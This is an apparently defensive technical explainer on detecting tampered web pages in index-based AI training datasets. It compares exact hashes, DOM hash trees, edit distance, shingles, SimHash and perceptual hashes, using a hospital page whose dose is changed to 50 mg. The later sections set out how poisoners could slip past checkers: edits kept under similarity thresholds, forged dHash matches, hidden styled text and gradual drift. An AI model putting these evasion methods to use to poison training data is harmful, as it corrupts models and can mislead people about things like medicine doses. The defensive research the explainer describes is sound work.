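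Only 1,920 pages (11.55%) gave the same hash at all 39 downloads. The other 88.45% gave at least two different hashes, including 2,670 pages (16%) that gave a different hash each time. By the second download, on 18 November 2017, about 40% of the pages had produced two different hashes. At the Internet Archive, 92.4% of pages changed at least once during the study.

The changes the researchers traced had innocent causes. One government page contained a script that picked one of three header pictures at random. In another case, the Internet Archive had no copy of an image, so the researchers' request prompted it to fetch the image from the live web, which changed the page by the next day. Perma.cc, an archive that saves pages on request, used a service from the internet company Cloudflare that disguises email addresses to prevent spam. As a result, every page with an email address in its HTML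 had different code at each download. Other changes came from software upgrades and failed connections.

The most common change was in a page's set of files, with some added, missing or replaced. The researchers checked for this change first and recorded only one kind of change per mismatch, so their counts understate the other kinds.

The 88.45% figure can't be used to estimate how often a training scraper would see a false alarm, partly because a hash that covers dozens of files fails if any one of them changes. If a page had 33 files and each had an independent 1% chance of changing, the page would have a 28% chance of changing (1 − 0.99^33). A scraper that collects text usually takes only the HTML. Many of the changes also came from the software that archives use to display old pages, which an ordinary fetch doesn't use. But live websites also use random content and disguised email addresses,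 so hashes of raw HTML would still cause some false alarms.

The researchers suggest storing several acceptable hashes for pages with a few legitimate versions. The page with the random header picture would need three. Storing several hashes wouldn't help with the pages that gave a new hash every time. Aturban and colleagues conclude that conventional hashing is unsuitable for checking archived pages as visitors see them, because at scale it may be impossible to tell the constant harmless changes from deliberate manipulation.

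### Which datasets and downloaders use hashes

Hashes in an index protect users only if the download program checks them. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, only two of the ten datasets they examined, the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub, included cryptographic hashes of their images. Neither came with an official download program. Among the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, the researchers found only one that could check the hashes. The FaceScrub program checked them by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate script.

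One version of LAION-5B included hashes computed from the text of each image's address and caption. These hashes cannot detect a replaced image, because the address and caption stay the same. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can fool them.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also published their own backup hashes for the datasets they held in original or nearly original copies. The age of the copy matters because a hash of a copy downloaded years after the first collection cannot detect alterations made in between.

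The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought. According to its documentation, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every raw image by default and stores it with the image's other details. Users have to turn on a separate option to compare that hash with a published one. The comparison has to happen during the download because the program can resize images, and a resized file no longer matches the original hash.

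Adoption since then seems patchy. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper, came without cryptographic hashes. As of April 2025, img2dataset's code had last changed in August 2024, according to the software index ecosyste.ms, so the program was no longer developing quickly. It is unclear how many people who download these datasets in 2026 turn the check on.

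### Digests in crawl archives

Web archives already record hashes of the pages they collect. Most, like Common Crawl, store pages in the WARC (Web ARChive) format, which has a field for a payload digest, a hash of the content that the server returned. The Internet Archive publishes these digests through a search service, and Common Crawl lists them in its index. To check whether the hospital page changed between two snapshots, someone can compare their digests without downloading either copy.

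If the digests match, the page is almost certainly unchanged. If they differ, the checker can retrieve both copies, extract their text and hash that instead. When only the time in the menu has changed, the text hashes should match, and the page can stay in the dataset. A user of an index-based dataset cannot make this second comparison, because the original text cannot be recovered from a published hash.

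Payload digests also have weaknesses. Servers often compress pages before sending them, and Aturban and colleagues point out that the digest depends on whether the archive stored the compressed or the plain version. Two crawling programs can therefore record different digests for identical content. Many archives also compute the digests with SHA-1, so a dishonest owner could in principle prepare two versions of a page with the same digest. Aturban, Alam and colleagues note in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) that the archive that serves a page usually supplies its hash as well. An intruder who can alter the stored page may therefore be able to alter the hash to match.

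## How does a tree of hashes show which part of a page changed?

A mismatch between two hashes shows only that something in the hashed data has changed, so the simplest way to locate the change is to hash the page in smaller pieces. Ardi and Heidemann (2019) did this in *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web*, to find copied pages rather than tampering. They split every page in a Common Crawl dataset from 2009 and 2010 at its paragraph and general-purpose container tags (`<p>` and `<div>`), then computed a SHA-1 hash of each piece. The 2.86 billion files yielded 40.5 billion hashes, or about 14 per file.

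Hashes of whole files were little use for finding copies, because people who copy pages usually add their own adverts or links. Even a small addition changes the file's hash, but it leaves the hashes of most of the file's pieces unchanged. To measure how much editing their method could tolerate, the researchers copied a blog of about 4,600 pages, averaging 48 pieces each, and repeatedly changed one random character in a random piece. On average, a page still counted as a copy after 86 to 96 of these edits, depending on which list of known pieces they compared it with.

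This result is useful for tamper detection because each edit changes the hash of only one piece. If a maintainer stored a list of such hashes for the hospital page and somebody changed "5 mg" to "50 mg", only the edited piece would stop matching its stored hash.

Ardi and Heidemann did not use the order of the pieces. Suppose four paragraphs on a page read "Adults", "50 mg", "Children" and "5 mg". Swapping the two doses would make both wrong but leave the page with the same set of hashes. A checker that kept the hashes in order would detect the swap, but it still could not distinguish pieces of the article from pieces of the comment area.

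### Building the tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, preserves both the order of the pieces and the way they nest. It follows the page's DOM tree and has a hash for every node. For a node v with children c₁ to cₖ, in the order in which they appear on the page, the rule is:

h(v) = H(tag of v, attributes of v, own text of v, h(c₁), …, h(cₖ))

H is a cryptographic hash function, as before. Attributes are the settings written inside a tag, such as a link's address. A node with no children has only its tag, attributes and text to hash, so the calculation starts with these nodes and works up to the root, which is the body on the hospital page.

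If the dose changes from "5 mg" to "50 mg", three of the page's seven hashes change:

```
body                       changed
├── menu                   same
├── article                changed
│   ├── heading            same
│   ├── paragraph          changed  ("5 mg" → "50 mg")
│   └── second paragraph   same
└── comment area           same
```

The paragraph's hash changes because its text did. The article's own tag and attributes are the same as before, but its hash also depends on the paragraph's hash, and the body's hash depends on the article's. The other four nodes keep their hashes because a node's hash depends only on the node itself and what is inside it. (Browsers store each piece of text as a separate node below its element, so the real tree would have more than seven nodes, but the principle is the same.)

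### Comparing two trees from the top

To find the change, the checker compares the old and new trees from the root downwards:

1. Compare the two root hashes. If they match, the trees are identical and the comparison is finished.
2. If they differ, compare the hashes of the root's children, pair by pair. If all of the children match, the change is in the root's own tag, attributes or text.
3. Skip every child whose hash matches, together with everything inside it. For each child whose hash differs, repeat step 2 with that child in place of the root.

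To find the altered dose, the checker compares the hash of the body, then those of the body's three children, then those of the article's three children. This takes seven comparisons, one for each node, so the method saves no comparisons on a page this small. If a visitor had instead added a line to the comment area, four comparisons would be enough, because the article's hash would match and the checker could skip the article's contents.

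The savings grow with the size of the page. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, in which every inner node has two children, has ten levels below the root. Finding one changed leaf takes one comparison at the root and two at each level, or 21 in total, while checking a flat list of hashes could take 1,024. But few web pages are this well balanced. If a comment area has 1,000 comments directly below it, the checker has to compare all 1,000 hashes to be sure of finding every change.

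Comparing two hashes takes almost no time, so these savings matter most when the two trees are on different computers. *Digest Values for DOM (DOMHASH)* (Maruyama, Tamura and Uramoto, 2000) describes such a case, in which a client sends a server the root hash of its stored copy of a document. If the hash matches the server's current version, the server sends nothing. Otherwise, the server looks for the client's version among its older copies, compares the two trees and sends only the parts that have changed.

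### Locating changes does not reduce alarms

The root hash is about as sensitive as a hash of the whole page. A change to any tag, attribute or word changes it, so a maintainer who published only root hashes would get nearly the same false alarms as before. For instance, the time shown in the hospital's menu will still change the root hash at every request.

A full tree shows that this mismatch comes from the menu and that the article's hash still matches. A developer whose text extraction drops menus can then keep the page. Ignoring the menu's hash means missing a link planted there, just as deleting the menu would. But if the index includes a hash for every node, its publisher doesn't have to make that choice for everyone, and each user can choose which parts of the page to check based on what their extractor keeps.

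A user can also check one paragraph if the maintainer published only the page's root hash. To check the dose on the hospital page, the user needs the original hashes of the heading, the second paragraph, the menu and the comment area, as well as the tags and attributes of the article and the body. From these and the newly fetched paragraph, the user can compute the article's hash and then the body's. If the body's hash equals the published root, the paragraph is unaltered, even if the menu has changed since.

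The user doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the four extra hashes, because a wrong hash produces a wrong root (Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues, 2026, *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*). Only the root has to come from a source the user trusts.

### Finding a paragraph that has moved

Suppose the hospital redesigns the page and puts the dose paragraph inside a coloured box. The article's children are now the heading, the box and the second paragraph. Comparing the old and new trees from the top pairs the old paragraph with the new box. Their hashes differ, just as they would if the hospital had replaced the paragraph with something else.

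The article and the body have new hashes, but the paragraph still has its old one. A checker can therefore build a lookup table of the hashes of every subtree (a node and everything inside it) in the old page. If it finds the paragraph's hash in the table, the paragraph is unchanged and has only moved. If an attacker had altered the dose while adding the box, the paragraph's new hash would not be in the table.

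The same table helps when somebody inserts a paragraph at the top of an article. The lookup still finds every later paragraph, even though each has moved down one place and a comparison by position would pair it with the wrong one.

Repeated content is harder to match because identical subtrees have identical hashes. The most common piece in Ardi and Heidemann's data was an empty paragraph. If a page contains twenty of these and one disappears, the table cannot show which one.

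### DOMHASH

Published designs differ in what they hash and how they match nodes. DOMHASH is the most precisely specified. Maruyama and colleagues at IBM published it as an informational memo, not an internet standard. They wrote it for XML, a stricter relative of HTML, to support both digital signatures and document comparison.

The hash of a piece of text covers a code for the node's type followed by the text. An attribute's hash covers its type code, its name, a separator and its value. An element's hash covers:

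- its type code and tag name
- the number of its attributes, and their hashes in alphabetical order of name
- the number of its children, and their hashes in page order.

The separators and counts prevent different nodes from producing the same input to the hash function. Without a separator, an attribute named "a" with the value "bc" would look the same as one named "ab" with the value "c".

DOMHASH ignores comments in the code, which are notes that browsers don't display. It still hashes readers' comments on an article, because those are ordinary text. It also merges adjacent pieces of text, because parsers may split the same text differently.

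The memo proposes only that the server match nodes by comparing hashes recursively from the root. It doesn't explain how to pair children when one is new or has moved, so a checker would also need something like the lookup table. The memo includes no tests or running times, but the work should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the document because each node needs to be hashed only once.

### X-tree Diff

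Kim and Lee (2003), in *X-tree Diff*, designed their algorithm to detect defacement, in which intruders replace a website's content with their own. Every node has a 128-bit hash that covers its whole subtree. A later paper on an extended version, by Lee and Kim, in *X-tree Diff+*, gives the formulas:

nMD(N) = hash(label of N, value of N)

tMD(N) = hash(nMD(N), tMD(C₁), …, tMD(Cₙ))

An element's label is its tag name, and its value is its list of attributes. The value of a piece of text is the text itself. The hash nMD covers a node alone, while tMD also covers the node's children C₁ to Cₙ and everything inside them. With both hashes, a checker can tell whether a node itself has changed or only something inside it.

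The original algorithm matches the two versions of a page in four steps:

1. Match every subtree whose hash occurs exactly once in each version.
2. Work upwards from these matches. If the parents of two matched nodes have the same tag, match them too, and continue with their parents.
3. Work downwards from the root through the children that are still unmatched. Match those with the same hash, and then those with the same tag and the same position among siblings with that tag.
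4. Treat any remaining nodes as inserted or deleted.

When the dose changes, step 1 matches the menu, the heading, the second paragraph and the comment area. Step 2 matches the article and the body. Step 3 pairs the old dose paragraph with the new one because each is the first paragraph in the article. The only difference left is the changed text inside that paragraph. If the hospital had added the coloured box instead, step 1 would have matched the paragraph at its new depth, and only the box would have been left as an insertion.

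Repeated subtrees, such as empty paragraphs, are left until step 3, when the matches around them can help place them. Kim and Lee introduced this delay to reduce wrong matches. The extended version also recognises copied subtrees, and it adds a step that finds nodes whose children mostly have matches under a different parent and corrects the pairing.

X-tree Diff's running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, even in the worst case. Methods that look for the smallest possible set of edits (the tree edit distance problem) generally take much longer, so X-tree Diff uses a reasonable match that may not be the best one.

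Kim and Lee tried the algorithm on about 11,000 home pages from about 20 websites. A commercial intrusion detection system also used it to report suspicious changes. Lee and Kim later compared the original algorithm, its extended version and a rival called XyDiff on artificial documents. The original was the fastest and XyDiff the slowest, but all three matched documents with tens of thousands of nodes in less than a quarter of a second. These times exclude building the trees and computing the hashes.

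The extended version also matched a larger share of nodes than the other two, though some of those matches may be wrong. None of these figures measures how many real attacks the method would catch.

The 128-bit hash is also too short to stop a dishonest owner, because finding a collision takes about 2^64 attempts at most. Switching to SHA-256 would fix this without changing the matching steps.

### Methods that add instead of hashing

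Some simpler designs add up the values of a node's children to get the node's own value. *A Novel Approach for Web Page Change Detection System* (Khandagale and Halkarnikar, 2010) describes a program that converts a page's HTML to XML, builds a DOM tree and gives each node a value called a signature. The program compares the signatures of the old and new pages and saves time by skipping subtrees that have not changed.

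*An Efficient Algorithm for Web Page Change Detection* (Goel, 2012), a master's thesis from Thapar University in India, summarises this method. Each piece of text has a hash, and the signature of any node above it is the sum of its children's signatures. Khandagale and Halkarnikar claim that their system also highlights changes to attributes, such as a new font or colour, but according to Goel it considers only text.

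A sum is the same in any order, so if somebody swaps the adult and child doses in the earlier example, the signature of the element that contains them does not change. The checker then skips that element and misses the swap. In a hash tree, the swap changes the parent's hash because that hash depends on the order of the children's hashes.

Goel's own algorithm does not include any text in its values. Each type of tag has a number, and a leaf's "hash" is that number plus the leaf's level in the tree. The "tag value" of an inner node is the sum of its children's values. Suppose the menu has the number 1, headings 2, paragraphs 3 and the comment area 4, and the body is at level 0:

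| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Heading | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Each paragraph | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Article | 4 + 5 + 5 | 14 |
| Comment area | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Body | 2 + 14 + 5 | 21 |

To find changes, Goel's algorithm compares the number of nodes at each level and the tag values of their parents. A higher value means that somebody has added a node, and a lower one means that somebody has removed one. As specified, the algorithm can register only changes to tags and levels, although Goel says that it detects changes to content as well as structure. All of these values stay the same when "5 mg" becomes "50 mg", and the algorithm would miss most of the tampering that matters for training data. The thesis demonstrates it with screenshots of two small examples and reports no accuracy or running time.

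### Separate hashes for structure and text

A redesign and a false dose both change the root hash. To tell them apart without searching the tree, a checker can compute two hashes for each element. The structure hash s covers tags, attributes and nesting, and the text hash t covers only the words:

s(v) = H(tag of v, attributes of v, s(c₁), …, s(cₖ))

t(v) = H(all the text inside v, in reading order)

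The text hash covers all the words inside an element as one continuous passage. If it combined the children's hashes level by level, as the structure hash does, wrapping a paragraph in a new element would change the text hash even though the words were the same.

| Edit to the article | Structure hash | Text hash |
|---|---|---|
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | Same | Changed |
| The dose paragraph moves into a box | Changed | Same |
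| A link leads to a different site | Changed | Same |
| Somebody adds a paragraph | Changed | Changed |

As the table shows, a new box and a redirected link both change only the structure hash, because a link's address is an attribute. This is a weakness, since a new box is usually harmless and a redirected link may not be. A third hash for the addresses of links and media would distinguish the two changes.

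Computing a text hash for every element also means hashing each word once for every element that contains it. On a deeply nested page, it may be better to compute text hashes only for large parts, such as the article and the comment area.

Sharma (2013) describes a similar division, with a "Text Code" to detect changes to content and a separate signature. The code depends on the position of every character, so it can reflect order, unlike a sum of signatures.

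### When identical pages give different trees

All of these methods assume that the same HTML always produces the same tree, but the tree also depends on the parser. Maruyama and colleagues warn that even parsers that follow the XML standard can produce different trees, because only some fill in default attributes that the document leaves out and because some older character encodings are ambiguous.

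HTML is even less predictable, because many pages contain errors and parsers repair them differently. Parsers can also handle correct HTML differently. If a table's code doesn't include a `tbody` element, which groups its rows, browsers add one but some other parsers don't. This changes the table's hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The rows keep their hashes, so a lookup table can still find them. As with text extractors, it is safest for the maintainer and every user to run the same version of the same parser.

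The order of attributes can also cause false alarms. A server may write a link's address before its style name one day and after it the next. Browsers treat the two versions as the same, and DOMHASH gives them the same hash because it sorts the attributes. X-tree Diff stores the attributes as a single string, and Lee and Kim don't mention sorting them, so the same link could have two hashes.

Line breaks between tags can also affect the hashes. DOMHASH ignores text only if it has no characters, and a line break is a character. If the hospital's software starts to indent its HTML differently, many hashes will change, although no reader would see any difference. Removing blank text before hashing prevents this.

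### Hashing is cheap compared with fetching

The checker has to download the whole page to compute its hashes. Skipping identical subtrees saves comparisons but not downloads, which probably use most of the resources.

Tadi and colleagues measured this for cloud storage. They placed 1,000 files of random data, 49 megabytes in total, on a storage server and built a tree with one leaf per file. They recorded the root hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Checking all the files took an average of 1.39 seconds over five runs. Retrieving the files took 94% of that time, hashing them took 3.6%, and creating and checking the proofs that linked each file to the root took 1.2%.

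The study tested cloud objects, not web pages, and each step's share of the time would be different for a crawl. The storage server, the checking program and a test version of the blockchain all ran on one machine, so the files never crossed a network. Fetching pages from distant web servers would take longer, so hashing would be an even smaller share of the total. But a web checker also has to parse HTML into a tree, which may well take longer than hashing. The study didn't need this step, and Lee and Kim left it out of their timings.

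A training scraper downloads pages anyway, so the check adds only parsing and hashing. Ardi and Heidemann split and hashed 2.86 billion files in 18 hours, using about $650 of rented computing time, or roughly 23 cents per million files. The files were already in Amazon's cloud, and the researchers split the HTML at its tags without building DOM trees, so a full hash tree would cost more.

Checking a finished dataset against the live web means downloading every page again. Tadi and colleagues examined checking a random sample instead, which requires fewer downloads. With 10 altered files among 1,000, checking 100 files found at least one altered file about 65% of the time, and checking 300 did so 97% of the time.

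Sampling works much less well when altered pages are rare. If somebody had altered 250 of the 3.15 billion documents behind Olmo 3's training mix, a random check of a million documents would have about an 8% chance of including any of them.

Storing the hashes also takes space. A page with 1,000 elements needs 32,000 bytes for one SHA-256 hash per element, more than the text of many pages. A developer who has a full earlier copy of the page doesn't need to store the hashes, because they can build both trees when they compare the copies. The maintainer of an index-based dataset can't republish the pages, so they have to choose between publishing many hashes, which let users locate a change, and publishing only the root, which shows that the page changed but not where.

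Publishing many hashes also makes short passages easier to guess. Anyone who knows the wording "Adults may take … mg once a day" can hash that sentence with every plausible dose and see which result matches the published hash. This does no harm for the hospital's public advice, but it could expose a name or telephone number that a page's owner has since removed.

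## Which edits does each method notice, and which does it miss?

An exact hash changes whenever the page does, but most changes don't matter. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), a study of how long AI search tools can safely reuse stored web pages, gives a rough idea of how many do. The researchers had a small language model review 396 cases in which a page's hash had changed within 24 hours, and it judged that 34.3% of the changes would make an answer based on the old copy wrong. In a separate test with 250 questions, the researchers compared answers generated from the old and new pages and found that 17.2% of the changes caused an actual error.

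Comparing the text directly has the same problem. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark built from successive Wikipedia snapshots, tested character-by-character comparison as a way to find factual changes. Its accuracy was 20.85%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of factual changes found, was 34.50%. A method that flagged every edit would get the same scores if about one edit in five were factual.

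Similarity measures score how alike two versions are, so a checker can ignore small differences and report only large ones. This works well if harmful changes are usually larger than harmless ones.

### Tree edit distance

One way to measure a difference is to count the edits needed to turn the old DOM tree into the new one. Tree edit distance is the smallest possible count. *Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (2022) defines three operations:

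- **Relabel:** change a node's label. On a web page, the label could be an element's tag and attributes, or a piece of text.
- **Delete:** remove a node and attach its children to its parent.
- **Insert:** add a node below a parent, and move some of the parent's children below the new node if necessary.

Each operation can have its own cost. With unit costs, every operation counts as one.

Suppose the hospital puts its dose paragraph inside a coloured box. This takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. If an attacker instead changes "5 mg" to "50 mg", this takes one relabelling of the text, so the distance is also 1. Any threshold that allows the box will therefore allow the false dose.

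Other rules can make the harmless box score higher than the false dose. In a variant that Selkow studied, an edit can insert or delete only leaves or whole subtrees. The checker can't add a box around the paragraph in one edit, so it has to relabel the paragraph as a box, relabel the text as a paragraph and insert the text again below it. The box now counts as three edits, and the false dose still counts as one. A checker could give changes to text more weight than changes to elements, but then a corrected spelling mistake would count as much as the false dose.

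The distance also depends on whether order counts. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), a survey, distinguishes ordered trees, in which the left-to-right order of nodes matters, from unordered trees, in which only the nesting does. None of the three operations moves a subtree, so moving a section of 20 nodes in an ordered tree can increase the distance by up to 40 (20 deletions and 20 insertions). In an unordered tree, moving the section among its siblings doesn't change the distance, but neither does swapping neighbouring paragraphs that give the doses for adults and children.

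Unordered distances are also NP-hard to compute, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Ordered distances are easier to compute but still slow. *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007) traces the problem to Tai, whose 1979 algorithm could take time proportional to n⁶ for two trees of n nodes. Zhang and Shasha reduced this to n⁴ in 1989, and *An O(n^3)-Time Algorithm for Tree Edit Distance* reduced it to n³. For two pages of 1,000 nodes each, n³ is a billion steps, while a hash tree needs only 1,000 hashes per page. The distance is therefore worth computing only for pages whose hashes have changed.

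### Matching elements in pairs

A checker can also pair each old element with the new element it most resembles, then compare each pair. Two old elements may have the same best match. The Hungarian algorithm resolves such conflicts by finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total difference.

Suppose the hospital's two paragraphs swap places while an attacker changes the dose. The dose paragraph has eight words, and only one of them is new, so its old and new versions differ by 1/8, or 0.125. If the two paragraphs have no words in common, the differences are:

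| | New first paragraph | New second paragraph ("50 mg") |
|---|---|---|
| Old dose paragraph ("5 mg") | 1 | 0.125 |
| Old second paragraph | 0 | 1 |

Pairing the elements by position gives a total of 2. Pairing them crosswise gives 0.125, so the algorithm uses that pairing. The checker can then detect that one word has changed in a paragraph that has moved. A lookup table of hashes would not have matched the altered paragraph.

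The Hungarian algorithm's running time also grows with n³. Khoury, El-Mawas and colleagues (2007) used it to compare the trees of web pages in *An Efficient Web Page Change Detection System*, and added three optimisations that use properties of HTML and rules of thumb to try to stop it early. They report that this reduced the growth to n², which for 1,000 nodes means roughly a million steps instead of a billion. Their system also lets users choose which zones of a page to monitor and highlights changes there. The algorithm is good at finding the altered paragraph, but a difference of 0.125 doesn't show that the new word is dangerous.

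### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Many checkers ignore the tree and compare only text. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes several such methods that search engines have used to find nearly identical pages. One is to break the text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of k words, usually stored as hashes. With k = 5, "Adults may take 5 mg once a day" gives four shingles, and the first two are "Adults may take 5 mg" and "may take 5 mg once".

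The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A text of 500 words has 496 five-word shingles. Suppose these are all distinct and somebody replaces one word in the middle. Five shingles contain that word, so five disappear and five new ones take their place. The two versions share 491 shingles out of 501, which gives a similarity of 0.98.

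The same calculation ranks other edits in an odd order. The test comments in the HalfLife study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, averaged about 38 words, so the last row uses a comment of that length.

| Edit to a 500-word text | Shared shingles | Different shingles in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two halves swap places | 492 | 500 | 0.984 |
| Somebody inserts "not" in the middle | 492 | 501 | 0.982 |
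| "5" becomes "50" in the middle | 491 | 501 | 0.980 |
| A reader adds a 38-word comment at the end | 496 | 534 | 0.929 |

The size of a change does not measure its importance. Adding a polite reader comment changes the page more than three times as much as raising a dose to a tenfold overdose. Inserting "not", which reverses the meaning of a sentence, changes the page by almost the same amount as swapping the two halves of the text.

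Choosing a different k doesn't solve this. Longer shingles make a one-word change look bigger because more shingles contain the word, but they do the same for a corrected spelling mistake.

Storing every shingle takes a lot of space, so checkers often use min-hash, which Broder and colleagues introduced. It reduces each set of shingles to a short signature, and the probability that two signatures match equals the Jaccard similarity of the sets. With 100 independent signatures per text, about 98 would match after the change of dose.

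### SimHash

SimHash, which Charikar invented, reduces a whole text to a single short fingerprint. Similar texts get similar fingerprints, which is not true of a cryptographic hash. Manku and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Convert the text to a list of features. These are mostly words, after changing capitals to lower case, removing very common words (stop words) and reducing the rest to their stems. Give each feature a weight.
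2. Hash each feature to 64 bits.
3. For each of the 64 positions, add the weights of the features that have a 1 there and subtract the weights of those that have a 0.
4. Set each bit of the fingerprint to 1 if its total is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

The checker compares two pages by counting the bits that differ between their fingerprints. Manku and colleagues, who worked with 8 billion web pages, recommend treating two pages as near-duplicates if no more than three bits differ. They sampled pairs at each distance from one to ten bits and judged them by hand. With the three-bit limit, about 75% of the pairs the method reported were near-duplicates, and it found about 75% of the near-duplicates in the sample.

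We can learn little about tampering from this test, because the researchers wanted to ignore small differences. They counted a pair as correct if the pages differed only slightly, for instance in adverts, counters or timestamps. A pair that differed only in the dose of a medicine would probably have counted as correct too.

The expected share of bits that an edit changes is roughly the angle between the weight vectors of the original and edited pages, divided by π. Suppose a page has 300 features of equal weight and an attacker replaces one of them. The cosine of the angle is 299/300, and on average about 1.7 of the 64 bits change. If a visitor instead posts a comment that adds 25 new features, about 5.7 bits change. A checker with a three-bit limit would therefore usually miss the attacker's edit and report the comment.

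### Perceptual hashes for images

Perceptual hashes apply the same idea to images. The difference hash, or dHash, shrinks an image to a small grid of grey cells and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour, commonly in 64 bits. Recompressing or resizing an image hardly changes this pattern, so many of the harmless images that failed Carlini and colleagues' exact check would probably pass a perceptual hash check.

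*Scrooge* (Büsser, Kressebuch and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows security testers which pages of a web application have changed since their last test. The tool compares screenshots using dHash, and also uses Jaccard similarity and a simple form of tree comparison. In one test, with seven deliberate changes to a copy of an online shop, at least one of the tool's detectors detected each change, and there were no false alarms.

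That result does not apply to training data. The researchers kept the shop's database as similar as possible in the two versions, which removed most of the ordinary changes that could cause false alarms. They were also looking for changes in what the shop could do, such as an extra step at the checkout. Their tree comparison counts missing elements and differences in the number of child elements, so it would miss a changed dose. The screenshots would miss it too, because one extra digit disappears when a whole page shrinks to a grid of a few dozen cells.

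An attacker can also make an entirely different picture match the original's perceptual hash. With dHash, the attacker only needs to adjust the brightness of different areas of the replacement picture until each comparison between neighbouring cells gives the same result as in the original.

### Eight edits to the hospital page

The table below compares the methods on the hospital page, assuming nothing else changes between the two fetches. "Yes" means the method detects the edit. The structure-only hash covers tags, attributes and nesting but no text. The tree edit distance uses unit costs and treats each piece of text as a separate node. SimHash uses the extracted text and the three-bit limit, and its results are for a page with a few hundred features.

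| Edit | Raw-byte hash | Extracted-text hash | Structure-only hash | Full hash tree | Tree edit distance | SimHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed style class | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| Added wrapper (the coloured box) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| Reordered sections (the two paragraphs swap places) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | No |
| Changed dose ("5 mg" to "50 mg") | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Usually not |
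| Inserted "not" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Probably not |
| Swapped link target | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
| New paragraph hidden by styling | Yes | If extracted | Yes | Yes | 2 | If extracted and long enough |
| New comment | Yes | If extracted | Yes | Yes | 2 | If extracted and long enough |

The raw-byte hash and the full hash tree notice all eight edits, including the harmless ones.

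The structure-only hash misses the reordering because the two paragraphs have the same tag and no attributes. The structure is therefore the same in either order. If one of the sections had contained a table, the hash would have changed.

SimHash misses the reordering because it adds up features without regard to their position. For the same reason, it gives the same fingerprint if an attacker swaps the doses for adults and children, unless some features are phrases instead of single words. It probably misses an added "not" because many stop-word lists include that word. After the checker removes stop words, "Adults may take 5 mg" and "Adults may not take 5 mg" can have identical features. Removing such words makes sense in a search engine, where they rarely help identify a page's topic.

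Text-based methods miss the new link target because text extraction usually discards it. The new address then isn't in the training text, but a crawler may follow it to more pages that the attacker controls.

Together, the extracted-text hash and the structure-only hash detect every edit in the table, but they cannot distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a false dose.

### Text extraction decides what needs checking

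An edit to a page affects a language model only if it changes the text the extractor produces, which is not the same as the text a reader sees.

A page's styling can hide a paragraph, for example by setting its text size to zero or giving it the same colour as the background. Neither the hospital's staff nor its visitors would notice such a paragraph. An extractor that works on the HTML without loading the style sheets can't tell that a style sheet hides the paragraph, so it may keep it. Some extractors may recognise hiding instructions written in the paragraph's own tag. The HalfLife experiments tested only visible comments, so they don't show how often hidden text gets through.

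Conversely, someone can edit a separate style sheet to hide an existing warning from readers. The page's HTML stays the same, and none of the methods in the table detects the change. This is bad for patients, but the extractor will probably still pass the warning on to the model.

A structural edit can change the training text without changing a word on the page. Extractors often use tag names and style classes to tell articles from adverts and menus. If an intruder changes a paragraph's class to "advert" and that paragraph warns against an overdose, the extractor may drop the warning. The hash of the extracted text would then change, although the table gives "No" for an ordinary renaming. The checker needs to extract the text again on every fetch to detect this.

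Advertisements change constantly but rarely reach the training text. The HalfLife researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Automated networks fill these slots, so a stranger could buy space on a page without the owner's approval. In 92.9% of them, the HTML contained only an empty placeholder, because a script fetches the advert later and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The researchers found no text adverts.

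Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Of the 40,746 advert slots they found, 75.9% held an advert in a frame from another website, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text within the page, none of it from advertisers. This text was stray program code and topic suggestions that Google shows when no advert fills a slot.

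A checker for a text dataset can therefore usually ignore these slots. If its crawler runs scripts, the suggestions and stray code may cause false alarms even when the hash covers only extracted text. The study also left out sponsored articles and other adverts that site owners place directly. These can be ordinary text in the HTML, so a checker has to treat them like the rest of the article.

### Room for small harmful changes

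An attacker who knows which similarity measure a checker uses can compute an edit's score in advance and shorten the edit until it stays below the threshold. A very short edit can be enough, since adding one digit to a dose makes it false. SimHash gives the attacker even more room, because the attacker can also try different filler words until enough bits return to their original values. A cryptographic hash has no threshold, so it doesn't offer these opportunities.

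An attacker can also get a large change past the checker through a series of small edits if the checker saves each accepted version as the new reference copy. After twenty rounds, the content may be completely different, although no two successive versions differed by much. Keeping the oldest trusted copy as a second reference would reveal the total change.

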